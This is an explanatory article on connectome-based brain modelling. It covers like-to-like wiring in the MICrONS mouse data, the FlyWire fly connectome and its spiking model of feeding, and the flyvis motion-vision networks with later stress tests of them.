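There is strong evidence for like-to-like wiring, but the effect is weak. Across 6,608 connected pairs, Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between the similarity of two neurons' responses and the size of the synapses joining them, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in size. Their P value, about 4 × 10⁻²¹, is hard to reconcile with such a small correlation. With this many pairs, it would imply a correlation closer to 0.12, which would still account for little more than 1% of the variation. Thousands of pairs are enough to distinguish even a very weak relationship from chance.

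Synapse size was related to feature similarity, with a similarly tiny P value, but showed no significant relationship with distance in the visual field (P = 0.45). Pairs joined by several synapses also had more similar features than pairs joined by one (P = 0.003), but not significantly more similar locations (P = 0.36).

All of these numbers come from one mouse. The statistics treat pairs of neurons as independent samples, so they measure confidence about this mouse and give little information about how much mice differ. The team also chose its first 40 sending neurons knowing how they responded, and picked only those that responded reliably and that the twin predicted reasonably well. Among fully proofread axons, the median neuron still had 43% of its endings marked as untraceable, not counting those that left the block. Some pairs counted as unconnected must therefore be connected, which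 would make the measured effect too small.

Ding and colleagues also found that neurons receiving signals from the same cell resembled each other more than their resemblance to the sender would explain. This held for three of the four combinations of areas. To explore what such wiring might be for, the team trained an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits. The network developed both this pattern and the pairwise one during training, and removing its like-to-like connections reduced accuracy more than removing other connections of the same strength. The result is suggestive, but nobody has done the equivalent experiment in the mouse.

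Like-to-like wiring helps to explain how the visual cortex is organised, and a modeller could use it to estimate roughly how likely two neurons are to connect where the map is incomplete. The tendency is far too weak to identify which two neurons connect, or to infer how a particular neuron behaves from its partners. It also doesn't establish whether similar responses lead neurons to connect or result from their connections.

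### Research on the map in 2026

*Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* uses connection tables from two MICrONS releases and a model of another part of the cortex. It attributes the non-random structure of cortical networks to the fact that neurons are continuous objects in space. An axon that reaches one cell is likely to pass that cell's neighbours too, so its targets will tend to cluster. This could account for part of the resemblance among neurons that share an input, but probably not all of it, because Ding and colleagues still found extra resemblance after allowing for which dendrites the axon could reach.

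*Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons* (2026) uses the matched cells to try to work out what a neuron responds to from its relationships with other neurons. Only 5,287 of the 12,894 matched MICrONS neurons were selective enough for orientation to be included in the orientation analysis. The study also covers 33 mice from a separate Allen Institute dataset, with some animals kept out of training. The comparison across animals matters because a neuron in one mouse's cortex has no exact counterpart in another's, as MICrONS Explorer explains, whereas many cells in flies do have counterparts in other flies.

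*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) uses the positions, connections and responses of about 12,000 matched excitatory neurons in the MICrONS data to constrain artificial recurrent networks. This approach uses some of the cortex's organisation but does not attempt to reproduce the mouse's brain.

### What an emulation would still need

Cutting the block out of the brain severed connections on every side. The thalamic axons that carry visual signals into it come from cells outside it, as do axons from other parts of the cortex. MICrONS Explorer (2026) therefore identifies the thalamic axons by where they enter the block. A simulation of the block would need the spikes arriving on all these incoming axons, and the team recorded none of them. Proofreading would complete the wiring inside the block but would not supply those spikes.

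The MICrONS map also doesn't measure synapse strength directly. The size of a synapse in the images is a useful proxy, but it doesn't give the voltage change that a spike produces or how long the change lasts. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a model of mouse V1 that takes the number of synapses per connection from MICrONS. It takes the strength and timing of their effects from experiments in which researchers placed electrodes on pairs of connected neurons in other animals, and applies those results by cell type. That is reasonable for modelling a typical circuit, but an emulation would need the values for the MICrONS mouse's own synapses. The images are also too coarse to show electrical synapses reliably.

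The map has only a little information about chemical modulation. MICrONS Explorer's *Data Release notes for the Cubic Millimeter (MM^3) Dataset* mention that annotators have identified axons that probably release neuromodulators. The map shows where these axons run, but not when they released their chemicals or how strongly nearby cells responded. The activity data are also too limited, and the consortium says Crick's challenge will remain unmet until most of the cells have been recorded at single-spike resolution.

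The map also does not show how synapses change over time, because the images capture each synapse only once. A modeller who wanted the simulated tissue to learn would have to take the learning rules from other experiments. The mouse was at most 81 days old during the recordings, and the mapped tissue comes from day 87, so some synapses may have changed in between.

The V1 Deep Dive (V1DD), public since August 2025, is another functional connectomics dataset of about a cubic millimetre. The Allen Institute's course text *Electron Microscopy* describes recordings of about 50,000 neurons in each of four mice, spanning the full depth of the cortex. *V1 Deep Dive Golden Mouse* (de Vries, da Costa and colleagues, 2026) provides the recordings from the mouse whose tissue the institute went on to map, already aligned with its wiring. Researchers can use V1DD to test whether like-to-like wiring is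 as strong in another individual, at least within V1. They cannot use it to test whether the rule holds between visual areas, because the mapped block contains only one.

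## The complete fruit fly connectome and a model that runs on it

A fruit fly's brain is small enough to map whole, so a model of it avoids most of the severed connections that make the MICrONS block hard to simulate. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024). On the same day, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues published *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), which presents a network of spiking neurons built on an earlier release of the map. Their work follows the order of the 2008 roadmap, from scan to parts list to simulation, though their parts are very crude.

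### How FlyWire reconstructed the brain

Another team had sliced and photographed the brain of one adult female and released the images. FlyWire's software realigned them and traced the neurons, and people corrected its mistakes online. Fly laboratories first corrected the neurons they were studying, then teams at Princeton and Cambridge corrected most of the rest, with help from volunteers. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimated the total effort at about 33 person-years. As a check, proofreaders went over 826 neurons again, and the earlier versions scored 99.2% on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus volume.

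The map is much less complete for synapses than for neurons. Software detected about 130 million synapses in the brain. It attached the sending side to a proofread neuron 94% of the time but the receiving side only 45%, because most receiving sites lie on fine twigs that nobody has joined to a cell. Both sides are attached for 54.5 million synapses, about 42% of those detected. Some detections are false, so Dorkenwald and colleagues count two neurons as connected only if they share at least five synapses. The images are too coarse to show electrical synapses.

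### Which synapses excite and which inhibit

Experts can often tell an excitatory synapse from an inhibitory one by its appearance in larger animals, but not in insects. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained an artificial neural network to make this distinction by identifying each synapse's neurotransmitter. They collected 211,564 synapses from 3,025 neurons whose neurotransmitter other laboratories had identified by molecular methods. The network received an image cube 640 nanometres wide, centred on a synapse, and classified the synapse as using one of six neurotransmitters.

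The network identified the correct neurotransmitter for 87% of synapses on neurons kept out of training. Eckstein and colleagues then assumed that each neuron releases only one of the six neurotransmitters, and assigned it the most common prediction among its synapses. This gave the right answer for 94% of neurons. If the network's errors were scattered at random, the most common prediction among 30 or more synapses would almost never be wrong, so the errors must cluster in particular cells. The network mislabelled Kenyon cells, which store memories of smells, as releasing dopamine when they release acetylcholine. It was right for only 33% of the cell types known to release serotonin.

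FlyWire treats acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory. But in flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit depending on the receptor, and nobody can yet tell from the images which it does across a whole brain.

### Maps of other flies

Two newer maps include the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a path from the eyes to the legs within one animal. *Nature* published the female map in June 2026, in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, and *Cell* published the male map in September. The male map has over 166,000 neurons, the most of any brain map so far, and 125 million connections, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). These connections seem to be single synapses, because *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), the preprint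 of the *Cell* paper, reports 312 million detected synapses, of which 40.1%, or 125 million, join two proofread neurons.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses with both cells identified | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female brain (FlyWire), October 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million (42% of those detected) | 33 person-years |
| Female brain and nerve cord, June 2026 | 155,916 | 18% of those detected | 39 person-years |
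| Male brain and nerve cord, September 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million (40% of those detected) | 44 person-years |

The female brain-and-cord study estimated how strongly each neuron can influence every other. The strongest influence on motor neurons came from sensory neurons in the same part of the body, while brain regions for learning and navigation had only weak effects on them. Rachel Wilson of Harvard, one of the researchers, said in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* that it is "kind of a mystery" how those regions affect behaviour so much through such weak connections.

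Comparing maps shows that flies share most of their wiring. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* matched FlyWire to the "hemibrain", an earlier map of about half of another female's brain. Nearly all the hemibrain's neurons had a counterpart of the same shape, although about a third of its proposed cell types did not reappear as distinct groups. An earlier version of that study, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, found that connections are highly conserved if they have more than 10 synapses or supply over 1% of the receiving cell's input. But the number of synapses in a connection varied a surprising amount, even within one animal. The most common cell type in the mushroom body, a centre of learning and memory, was almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the hemibrain.

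Differences between the sexes are also limited. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026) found 8,069 cell types that are the same in both sexes, 138 that differ, 289 found only in the male and 71 only in the female. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, just under 5% of the male's brain neurons are sex-specific or differ in form, but 12% are wired differently.

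A model built from one fly can therefore make predictions about other flies, and researchers have to test it on them because the mapped fly is dead. These tests cannot show whether the model has captured anything particular to the mapped fly, such as its memories.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire model

Shiu and colleagues treat every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, leaks charge and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Two equations govern neuron i:

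dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V_rest)) / T

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input acting on it. Without input, v returns to its resting value, V_rest, of −52 millivolts. The time constant T, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly this happens, and g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, then sits at −52 for 2.2 milliseconds before it can respond again. Its spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach the neurons it connects to. When a spike from neuron j arrives at neuron i, gᵢ changes by

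wⱼᵢ = sⱼ × nⱼᵢ × W_syn,

where n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W_syn is the effect of one synapse, 0.275 millivolts.

The synapse counts come from the connectome, and the signs from the transmitter predictions. The voltages and time constants, which are the same for every neuron, come from earlier experiments and models. Shiu and colleagues had to choose only W_syn, which they set so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second would make the motor neuron MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

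With these values, single connections are weak. The equations give a peak voltage change of about 0.16 × w when one spike arrives at a resting neuron. A spike through ten excitatory synapses therefore raises the voltage by about 0.4 millivolts, but the neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make the next neuron fire, and fly connections typically have fewer than 10. In practice, a model neuron fires when several of its inputs are active together or when one strong input fires rapidly.

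Articles about fly models give different neuron counts, mostly because FlyWire has released several versions of its map. Shiu and colleagues' model includes 127,400 proofread neurons from version 630. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* gives 127,978 for the same version, in which the visual areas were about 80% complete, and explains that most of the missing neurons were light-sensing cells. Version 783 has 139,255 neurons, but only 134,181 have a connection of at least five synapses. *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026) runs a similar model with 138,639 neurons. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives about 140,000 for Shiu and colleagues' model, a figure that fits version 783 but not the model as published.

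### From sugar to the mouthpart

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed mouthpart. The motor neuron MN9 activates the muscle that lifts the proboscis's largest segment. To simulate a taste of sugar, Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the proboscis's tip fire at random moments, at a chosen average rate, and used the model's equations to calculate how the other neurons responded.

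Each of these spikes raises g in the next cells, such as a neuron called G2N-1. When enough spikes arrive close together, those cells fire and pass the signal deeper into the brain's taste centre. The signal converges on the neurons that connect directly to MN9, and they push MN9 over its threshold. In a living fly, the proboscis would then lift. Silencing one type of these neurons, called Roundup, reduces MN9's firing in the model the most. Very few of the model's neurons respond to the sugar signal, 45 when the sugar neurons fire 10 times a second and 455 when they fire 200 times a second.

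The team chose W_syn to make sugar activate MN9, so this result is weak evidence for the model, although only 1 of 100 versions with shuffled connection weights reproduced it. The model also made MN9 fire more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which agrees with experiments in which flies bend the proboscis towards the food. The choice of W_syn could hardly have created this difference between left and right, because W_syn is a single setting for all synapses.

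### Testing the predictions in living flies

The largest test covered 106 cell types in the feeding region. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate each type in living flies and watched whether the largest segment of the proboscis moved. The model had predicted that 11 types would activate MN9 and 95 would not. Ten of the 11 moved the proboscis, as did four of the 95. The model's predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95%.

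This figure makes the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 cell types affect the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%. The model's positive predictions are more informative. Ten of the 11 were correct, and they identified ten of the 14 cell types that have an effect.

Accounts of the model give its accuracy as 91% or 95%. The paper's figure is 91%, for all 164 predictions that the team could check. Without the screen of 106 cell types, it falls to 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58. The predictions are mostly coarse, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether silencing it reduces feeding. The 91% figure doesn't mean that the model reproduces 91% of a fly's behaviour or brain activity, and Shiu and colleagues warn that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

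Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. It predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although earlier work had suggested that they help attract flies to low concentrations of salt. It also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would cancel the effect of a strong taste of sugar, but Ir94e neurons would not. Experiments in living flies confirmed these predictions. In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the cell, despite the similar synapse counts, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cause the difference, but nobody has yet tested their role in a fly.

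The results depend only modestly on W_syn. With the sensory input adjusted to compensate, accuracy was 88% when W_syn was raised by 30% and 85% when it was lowered by 30%. The assumption that glutamate is inhibitory mattered more. When the team made glutamate excitatory, neither bitter nor Ir94e neurons suppressed feeding, and the screen's false positive rate rose from 1% to 16%.

### The same settings in another fly

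Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues ran the model with all its published settings on the female brain-and-cord map (*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, 2026). This is a demanding test because Shiu and colleagues had chosen W_syn using a different fly. The network has 172,433 cells, including 6,404 labeled in the map as something other than neurons.

Driving the sugar neurons 100 times a second, the rate used to set W_syn, no longer made MN9 fire. At 200 times a second, MN9 fired about twice a second. Bitter and Ir94e neurons still suppressed MN9, but water neurons, which activate it in the original model, no longer did so. One likely reason is that this map includes both the sending and receiving cells for a much smaller share of its synapses, so a value of W_syn that suited FlyWire is too low here. If so, W_syn partly corrects for gaps in a particular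 map and does not measure a property of fly neurons.

Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways with known roles, using criteria they wrote beforehand, and seven passed. A pathway generally carried a signal if it supplied at least 2% of the target neuron's input. In one failure, cells that detect looming objects activated the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers the escape jump, but the giant fibre did not activate its motor neuron. Electrical synapses help to carry this signal in a living fly, and adding a connection by hand to stand in for them solved the problem. Any odour activated 68% of the model's Kenyon cells, compared with 5 to 10% in living flies, until the team cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength.

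### Why feeding and grooming are favourable tests

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because the taste neurons and the motor neurons of the proboscis both lie within FlyWire's map. The motor neurons for walking and flying are in the nerve cord, which the map doesn't cover. Antennal grooming also uses the legs, but biologists already knew which neurons leaving the brain trigger it, so the team could treat activity in those neurons as the model's output.

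Earlier experiments had identified many of the cells in the feeding and grooming circuits, so the team had known results to check the model against and genetic tools for switching the cells on and off. Both behaviours are also quick, unlearned reactions to a stimulus. John Tuthill of the University of Washington told The Transmitter that most published connectome models had so far made predictions about simple functions that researchers already understood from recordings. Another group has since used Shiu and colleagues' model to identify neurons that regulate walking. But the model's accuracy on feeding and grooming is a poor guide to how well it would predict courtship or navigation, which depend more on memory and internal state.

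### What the model cannot do

Every neuron in the model is silent until the experimenter stimulates some of them. Inhibition has no effect in a silent network, because the neurons can't fire any less. This probably explains why the model fails to predict that activating a cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis. Phantom inhibits Scapula, which inhibits Roundup. In a living fly, inhibiting Scapula may let Roundup fire, but in the model Scapula is already silent. Shiu and colleagues expect the model to do badly on any circuit with a lot of background inhibition.

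The model's neurons differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. Each is a single point, though parts of some large fly neurons work almost independently. The review *Connectomes* argues that this simplification limits such models to predictions about populations of neurons. The model also leaves out neuropeptides, slower chemical signals that can act at a distance. It wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea would not matter for feeding, and the team's follow-up experiment suggested that Usnea works by releasing a neuropeptide.

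The model has no hunger, arousal or other internal state, so the same taste always has the same average effect. In a living fly, hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and a few of the cells they connect to. The model's synapses also never change, so it cannot learn. Minnick and colleagues got their version to avoid an odour it had previously approached by adding a learning rule in which dopamine weakens certain synapses.

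## A fly vision model built from wiring and a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their model the same properties because a connectome doesn't show how neurons differ. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues tried to infer the missing properties in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They built a network with the measured wiring of the fly's motion-vision circuit, then adjusted the unmeasured quantities until the network could detect motion in video. They used no neural recordings in training, so they could test the trained network against decades of existing recordings. They released 50 trained versions under the name flyvis.

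### A repeating circuit

A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal grid. Each facet has a column of neurons behind it, and the circuit repeats almost unchanged from column to column. Some cell types respond mainly when the light gets brighter and others when it gets darker. Signals from several neighbouring columns converge on T4 and T5 cells, the first cells in the pathway that respond more to one direction of motion than to others. T4 cells detect moving bright edges, and T5 cells detect moving dark ones. Each type has four subtypes, a to d, one for each of four directions.

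Lappalainen and colleagues built their model from two partial reconstructions with 1,801 neurons between them, rather than from the FlyWire map. They used software to work out which column each neuron belonged to, then calculated the average number of synapses between each pair of cell types at each distance. They repeated this average circuit across 721 columns, so Flyvis represents a typical fly's motion circuit rather than any individual fly's. They explain in their supplementary notes that the reconstruction missed a known asymmetry in the input to T5 cells, which they filled in from published anatomy, and that they left out most neurons whose branches span many columns.

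### From 2.2 billion unknowns to 734

The voltage Vᵢ of each model neuron i follows the first of these equations, and the second gives the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + V_rest + eᵢ

wᵢⱼ = α × σ × N

Like many neurons in this part of a real fly's brain, these neurons do not fire spikes. The real ones release more neurotransmitter as their voltage rises, which the function f imitates by passing on positive voltages unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. The time constant τ sets how quickly the neuron responds, V_rest is its resting voltage, and e is the light input, which is zero for every cell except the eye's light sensors. N is the measured synapse count. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, which the team inferred mostly from the genes that each cell type expresses. α is the strength of a single synapse.

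Training adjusts only τ, V_rest and α. All cells of one type share the same τ and V_rest, and all connections between the same two types share the same α and σ. For example, the cell types Mi1 and Tm3 both send signals to T4 cells. Five synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell have half the effect of ten from another Mi1 cell to another T4 cell. But five synapses from a Tm3 cell may have more or less effect than five from an Mi1 cell, because each pair of types has its own α.

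Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many parameters they would have had to find under successively stronger assumptions:

| Assumption added | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| None: any cell may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Cells of one type share their properties and pattern of connections | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only 604 pairs of cell types connect, as in the connectome | about 55,000 |
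| Synapse counts set the relative strengths within each pair | 734 |

The final 734 parameters are 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. The network has 64 cell types, but one giant cell, CT1, counts twice because it works independently in two brain regions. With these parameters, the team could specify a network of 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. The eye's repeating structure gives the largest single reduction, cutting the number of parameters about 720-fold before any wiring data are used. The measured wiring then cuts it about another 520-fold over the last two steps.

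### Training on an animated film

The training task was to estimate optic flow, the speed and direction of motion at every point in a picture. Lappalainen and colleagues used clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known exactly, and reduced each frame to 721 brightness values, one per column. A small second network, the decoder, estimated the motion from the activity of 34 of the cell types. It received only their current activity, so it could not compare frames itself, and any information about motion had to come from the fly network. After each batch of clips, the training program calculated how each parameter had contributed to the error and adjusted it slightly to reduce the error. Training took about 250,000 of these rounds.

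The count of 734 excludes the decoder, which has another 7,427 parameters according to *FlyHack* (Dhawan 2026), a study that stress-tested flyvis. Dhawan's figures also show that flyvis is not very good at the task. On one set of clips, ten flyvis models averaged only 6% less error than a program that always reports no motion. Ordinary image-processing networks with the same number of parameters had 9% less error than that program, and much larger ones had 15% less. Flyvis may even have had an advantage, because its training clips probably included some of the clips used in this test.

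### Predictions for single neurons

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring, because several sets of parameters might solve the task equally well. They compared the ten that performed best with 26 earlier studies of real fly neurons. Experiments had already established whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light or dark. The median prediction across the ensemble was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30.

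The ensemble also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that their input cells have no preferred direction. The mechanism agreed with experiments too. In the model, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from the centre of its receptive field and slower inhibition from one side. When an edge comes from that side, the delayed inhibition arrives with the excitation and cancels much of it. When the edge comes from the other side, the excitation arrives first and the cell responds.

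The models also predicted motion sensitivity in TmY3, a cell type that nobody had tested. TmY3 receives no signals from T4 or T5, so it might be a separate motion detector. But the 50 models fell into four groups that differed in which direction TmY3 preferred, or whether it preferred one at all. Lappalainen and colleagues did not test the prediction in flies.

### What happens without the wiring or the training

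Lappalainen and colleagues also built sets of models that lacked some of the information. One set had the full wiring but random neuron and synapse properties, and only its decoder was trained. These models still predicted preferences for light or dark accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity and preferred direction poorly. The score of 32 out of 32 is weak evidence that training found realistic properties, because the wiring and signs give good predictions even when those properties are random. The direction results are a better test of the training.

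In five other sets, training had to find part of the wiring as well:

| Measured | Found by training, besides neuron properties |
|---|---|
| Which cells connect, and the signs | Connection strengths, without synapse counts |
| Which cell types connect, and the signs | Which cells connect, and how strongly |
| Which cells connect, and the synapse counts | Signs and the strength of a single synapse |
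| Which cells connect | Signs and connection strengths |
| Which cell types connect | Which cells connect, the signs and the strengths |

The models correctly predicted preferences for light or dark as long as the signs were measured. Knowing which individual cells connect, even without synapse counts, was enough to predict how direction-selective a cell is, but not which direction it prefers. Models with only cell-type wiring predicted neural activity poorly. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and likewise the four T5 subtypes, did not make the predictions worse. Merging all the cells into three types (excitatory, inhibitory and mixed) made them about as poor as random properties did.

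A network can do the task well and still be a poor guide to the fly's neurons. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) pruned a network with only cell-type wiring to the same number of connections as flyvis, then trained it further. Its optic-flow error was 2% lower than flyvis's. In a test of detecting approaching objects, nearly every kind of interference also disrupted it less than it did flyvis. These comparisons remove information from the wiring, whereas *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) later scrambled it.

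Training does add something that the wiring lacks. In *The (Butter)fly Dream*, Niimi (2026) ran film clips, both original and with two neighbouring frames swapped, through the 50 trained models and through untrained networks with the same wiring. Niimi then used a simple classifier to distinguish altered clips from originals based on the networks' activity. The classifier scored 0.73 with the trained models and 0.54 with the untrained ones, where guessing would score 0.5.

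### Why equally good models prefer opposite directions

In living flies, T4c cells prefer upward motion. Lappalainen and colleagues sorted the 50 models by how their T4c cells responded to the film clips and found three groups. In the first, the cells preferred upward motion, and the average task error was 5.297. In the second, they preferred downward motion, and the average error was 5.316, less than half a percent higher. In the third, they had no preferred direction, and the average error was 5.357.

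The difference between the first two groups comes from the cell types Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4c from opposite sides. In a real fly, Mi4 responds to light and Mi9 to dark. A bright edge triggers inhibition from Mi4, above the centre of T4c's receptive field, which suppresses the response to downward motion. In the models that preferred downward motion, Mi4 had learned to respond to dark and Mi9 to light. A bright edge then triggered inhibition from below, which suppressed the response to upward motion. The wiring allows either arrangement, and models with either one do about equally well on the task, presumably because the decoder trains alongside the network and can learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of whichever direction the cell prefers.

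If one recording shows that T4c prefers upward motion, experimenters can discard the models in which it does not, and the remaining ones also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. Without a recording, a modeller would have to choose by task error. Lappalainen and colleagues found that models with lower error had more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and the cells that supply them (a correlation of 0.60). But Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained such ensembles under nominally identical conditions and found that the group with the lowest error did not reliably match real flies. Tiny changes in the scores were enough to reorder the groups, which is not surprising when the gaps are as small as those for T4c.

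Choosing the best single model does not solve the problem either. Garcia-Duran and colleagues report that none of the 50 models has the right direction selectivity in all eight T4 and T5 subtypes. In the model with the lowest error, T4d prefers dark edges when it should prefer bright ones, so they had to replace T4d's properties with those from the second-best model before using the lowest-error model.

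### FlyHack's stress tests

Dhawan measured the preferred directions of all eight subtypes in all 50 models. Of the 400 directions, only 190 were within 45 degrees of the one the same subtype prefers in a fly. About 100 would be that close by chance, so the models do carry information about direction, but a typical model gets about half its subtypes wrong. The ten models with the lowest recorded error did better, with 51 out of 80 within 45 degrees.

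Before running most of the other tests, Dhawan wrote down what should happen if the models worked as the accepted account of the fly's circuit suggests. Several of these predictions failed:

- Silencing T4 and T5 should have left every model unable to report the direction of motion properly in more than two of eight test clips. This happened in 40 of the 50 models, while two models still passed on six clips. The test is imperfect because silencing these cells also removes eight of the decoder's 34 inputs.
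- The standard motion pathway contains 32 of the modelled cell types. With all the others silent, at least seven of the ten best-ranked models should have kept most of their direction tuning. Only one did, and only four of the full 50.
- Flies turn in response to certain stationary patterns of graded brightness, as if the patterns were moving. At least 35 models should have reported this illusory motion for both versions of the pattern. Three did so for each version, and none for both.

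Many flyvis models do reproduce another illusion, reverse-phi, in which a pattern that swaps dark and light as it moves appears to go backwards. At one speed, 46 of the 50 models gave the reversed direction. However, ordinary networks with no fly wiring, trained on the same task, also gave the reversed direction at some speeds. Reproducing the illusion is therefore poor evidence that flyvis detects motion as a fly does.

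Dhawan also looked for small groups of cell types that could preserve a model's own T4 and T5 tuning. Starting from a core of 21 types, the search succeeded in 25 models after adding between 3 and 15 more. Mi1 was in every successful group, but the other members varied. The importance of a single connection also depended on the method. A quick estimate of the effect of deleting a connection had a correlation of only 0.126 with the effect of replacing its signal with an average one, while an estimate designed for the replacement reached 0.872. Dhawan concludes that a claim about mechanism should name the trained model and the kind of intervention behind it. This seems right, and it weakens any explanation of the fly's circuit that relies on one flyvis model.

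Flyvis still has an advantage over the mouse twin. Its neurons affect each other through the measured wiring, so researchers can silence a cell type in the model and repeat the experiment in a fly.

### Circuits whose task is unknown

Lappalainen and colleagues knew which task to train their models on because physiologists had studied fly motion vision for decades. A referee in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File* objected to the first draft's claim that connectivity measurements alone had predicted neural activity, because the method also needed a known task, and recordings to pick out the realistic models. The published abstract more accurately refers to a "specified neural computation".

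For most circuits, nobody can specify the computation so precisely. A modeller could guess the task, but a network's success at it would not confirm the guess. *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026) trained a network with fly wiring to recognise colours and shapes and to distinguish numbers of objects, so the same wiring can support quite different tasks. Even the right task may not determine how a network solves it. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that networks with equal scores on a task can reach very different internal solutions.

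The fly's eye also suits the method unusually well because it repeats the same cell types many times. Flyvis has about 700 neurons per cell type, so each fitted value applies to hundreds of cells. The male fly's brain and nerve cord together have fewer than 20 neurons per type on average, so sharing parameters within each type would reduce their number by a much smaller factor.

Sparse wiring should help a trained copy of a network match the original. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared matching neurons. The median correlation between original and copy was 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. Adding rough estimates of the strengths, with errors of up to 50%, raised the median correlation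 above 0.9 at every density. Another referee questioned how much this last result meant, because the training explicitly rewarded the copies for staying close to the estimates.

When the task is unknown, a modeller can fit the free parameters to neural recordings instead. Dhawan cites theoretical work by Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, who found that wiring alone is often not enough to determine a network's activity, but that adding recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can be.

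## Does measured wiring beat shuffled wiring?

Flyvis and the model by Shiu and colleagues both depend on quantities that no connectome contains, so their success doesn't show how much the wiring contributed. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this question with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, stands in for a brain. The other, the student, has the teacher's wiring but not its neurons' properties, such as gain (how strongly each neuron responds to its input). They adjusted the student until it reproduced the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest. They based two of the teachers on fly connectomes, one from a larval circuit that controls movement and one from the adult head-direction circuit.

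A chain of three neurons shows why wiring alone may not determine activity. Suppose A drives B, B drives C, and each neuron's output is proportional to its input. If a modeller doubles B's gain and halves C's, C behaves exactly as before, but B is twice as active. A modeller who knows only the wiring and the behaviour of A and C cannot tell which version is right, but could find out from a single recording of B.

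Larger networks work similarly. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that a student fitted to a small number of recorded neurons could predict the unrecorded ones well above chance. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the total number of neurons. If a thousand neurons mostly rise and fall in five shared patterns, recording a few well-chosen cells can be enough to predict the rest. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons, so the wiring supplies a lot of information once a few neurons have been recorded. But the students had a perfect copy of the wiring and the same kind of neurons as their teachers, which no modeller of a real brain has.

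### Three ways to compare wirings

Modellers usually test whether wiring matters by comparing the measured connectome with a shuffled version of it, called null wiring. A common method takes two connections, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. After many swaps, every neuron has different partners but as many inputs and outputs as before, so researchers call the shuffle degree-preserving. If the model works worse with the shuffled wiring, they conclude that the wiring matters for the task.

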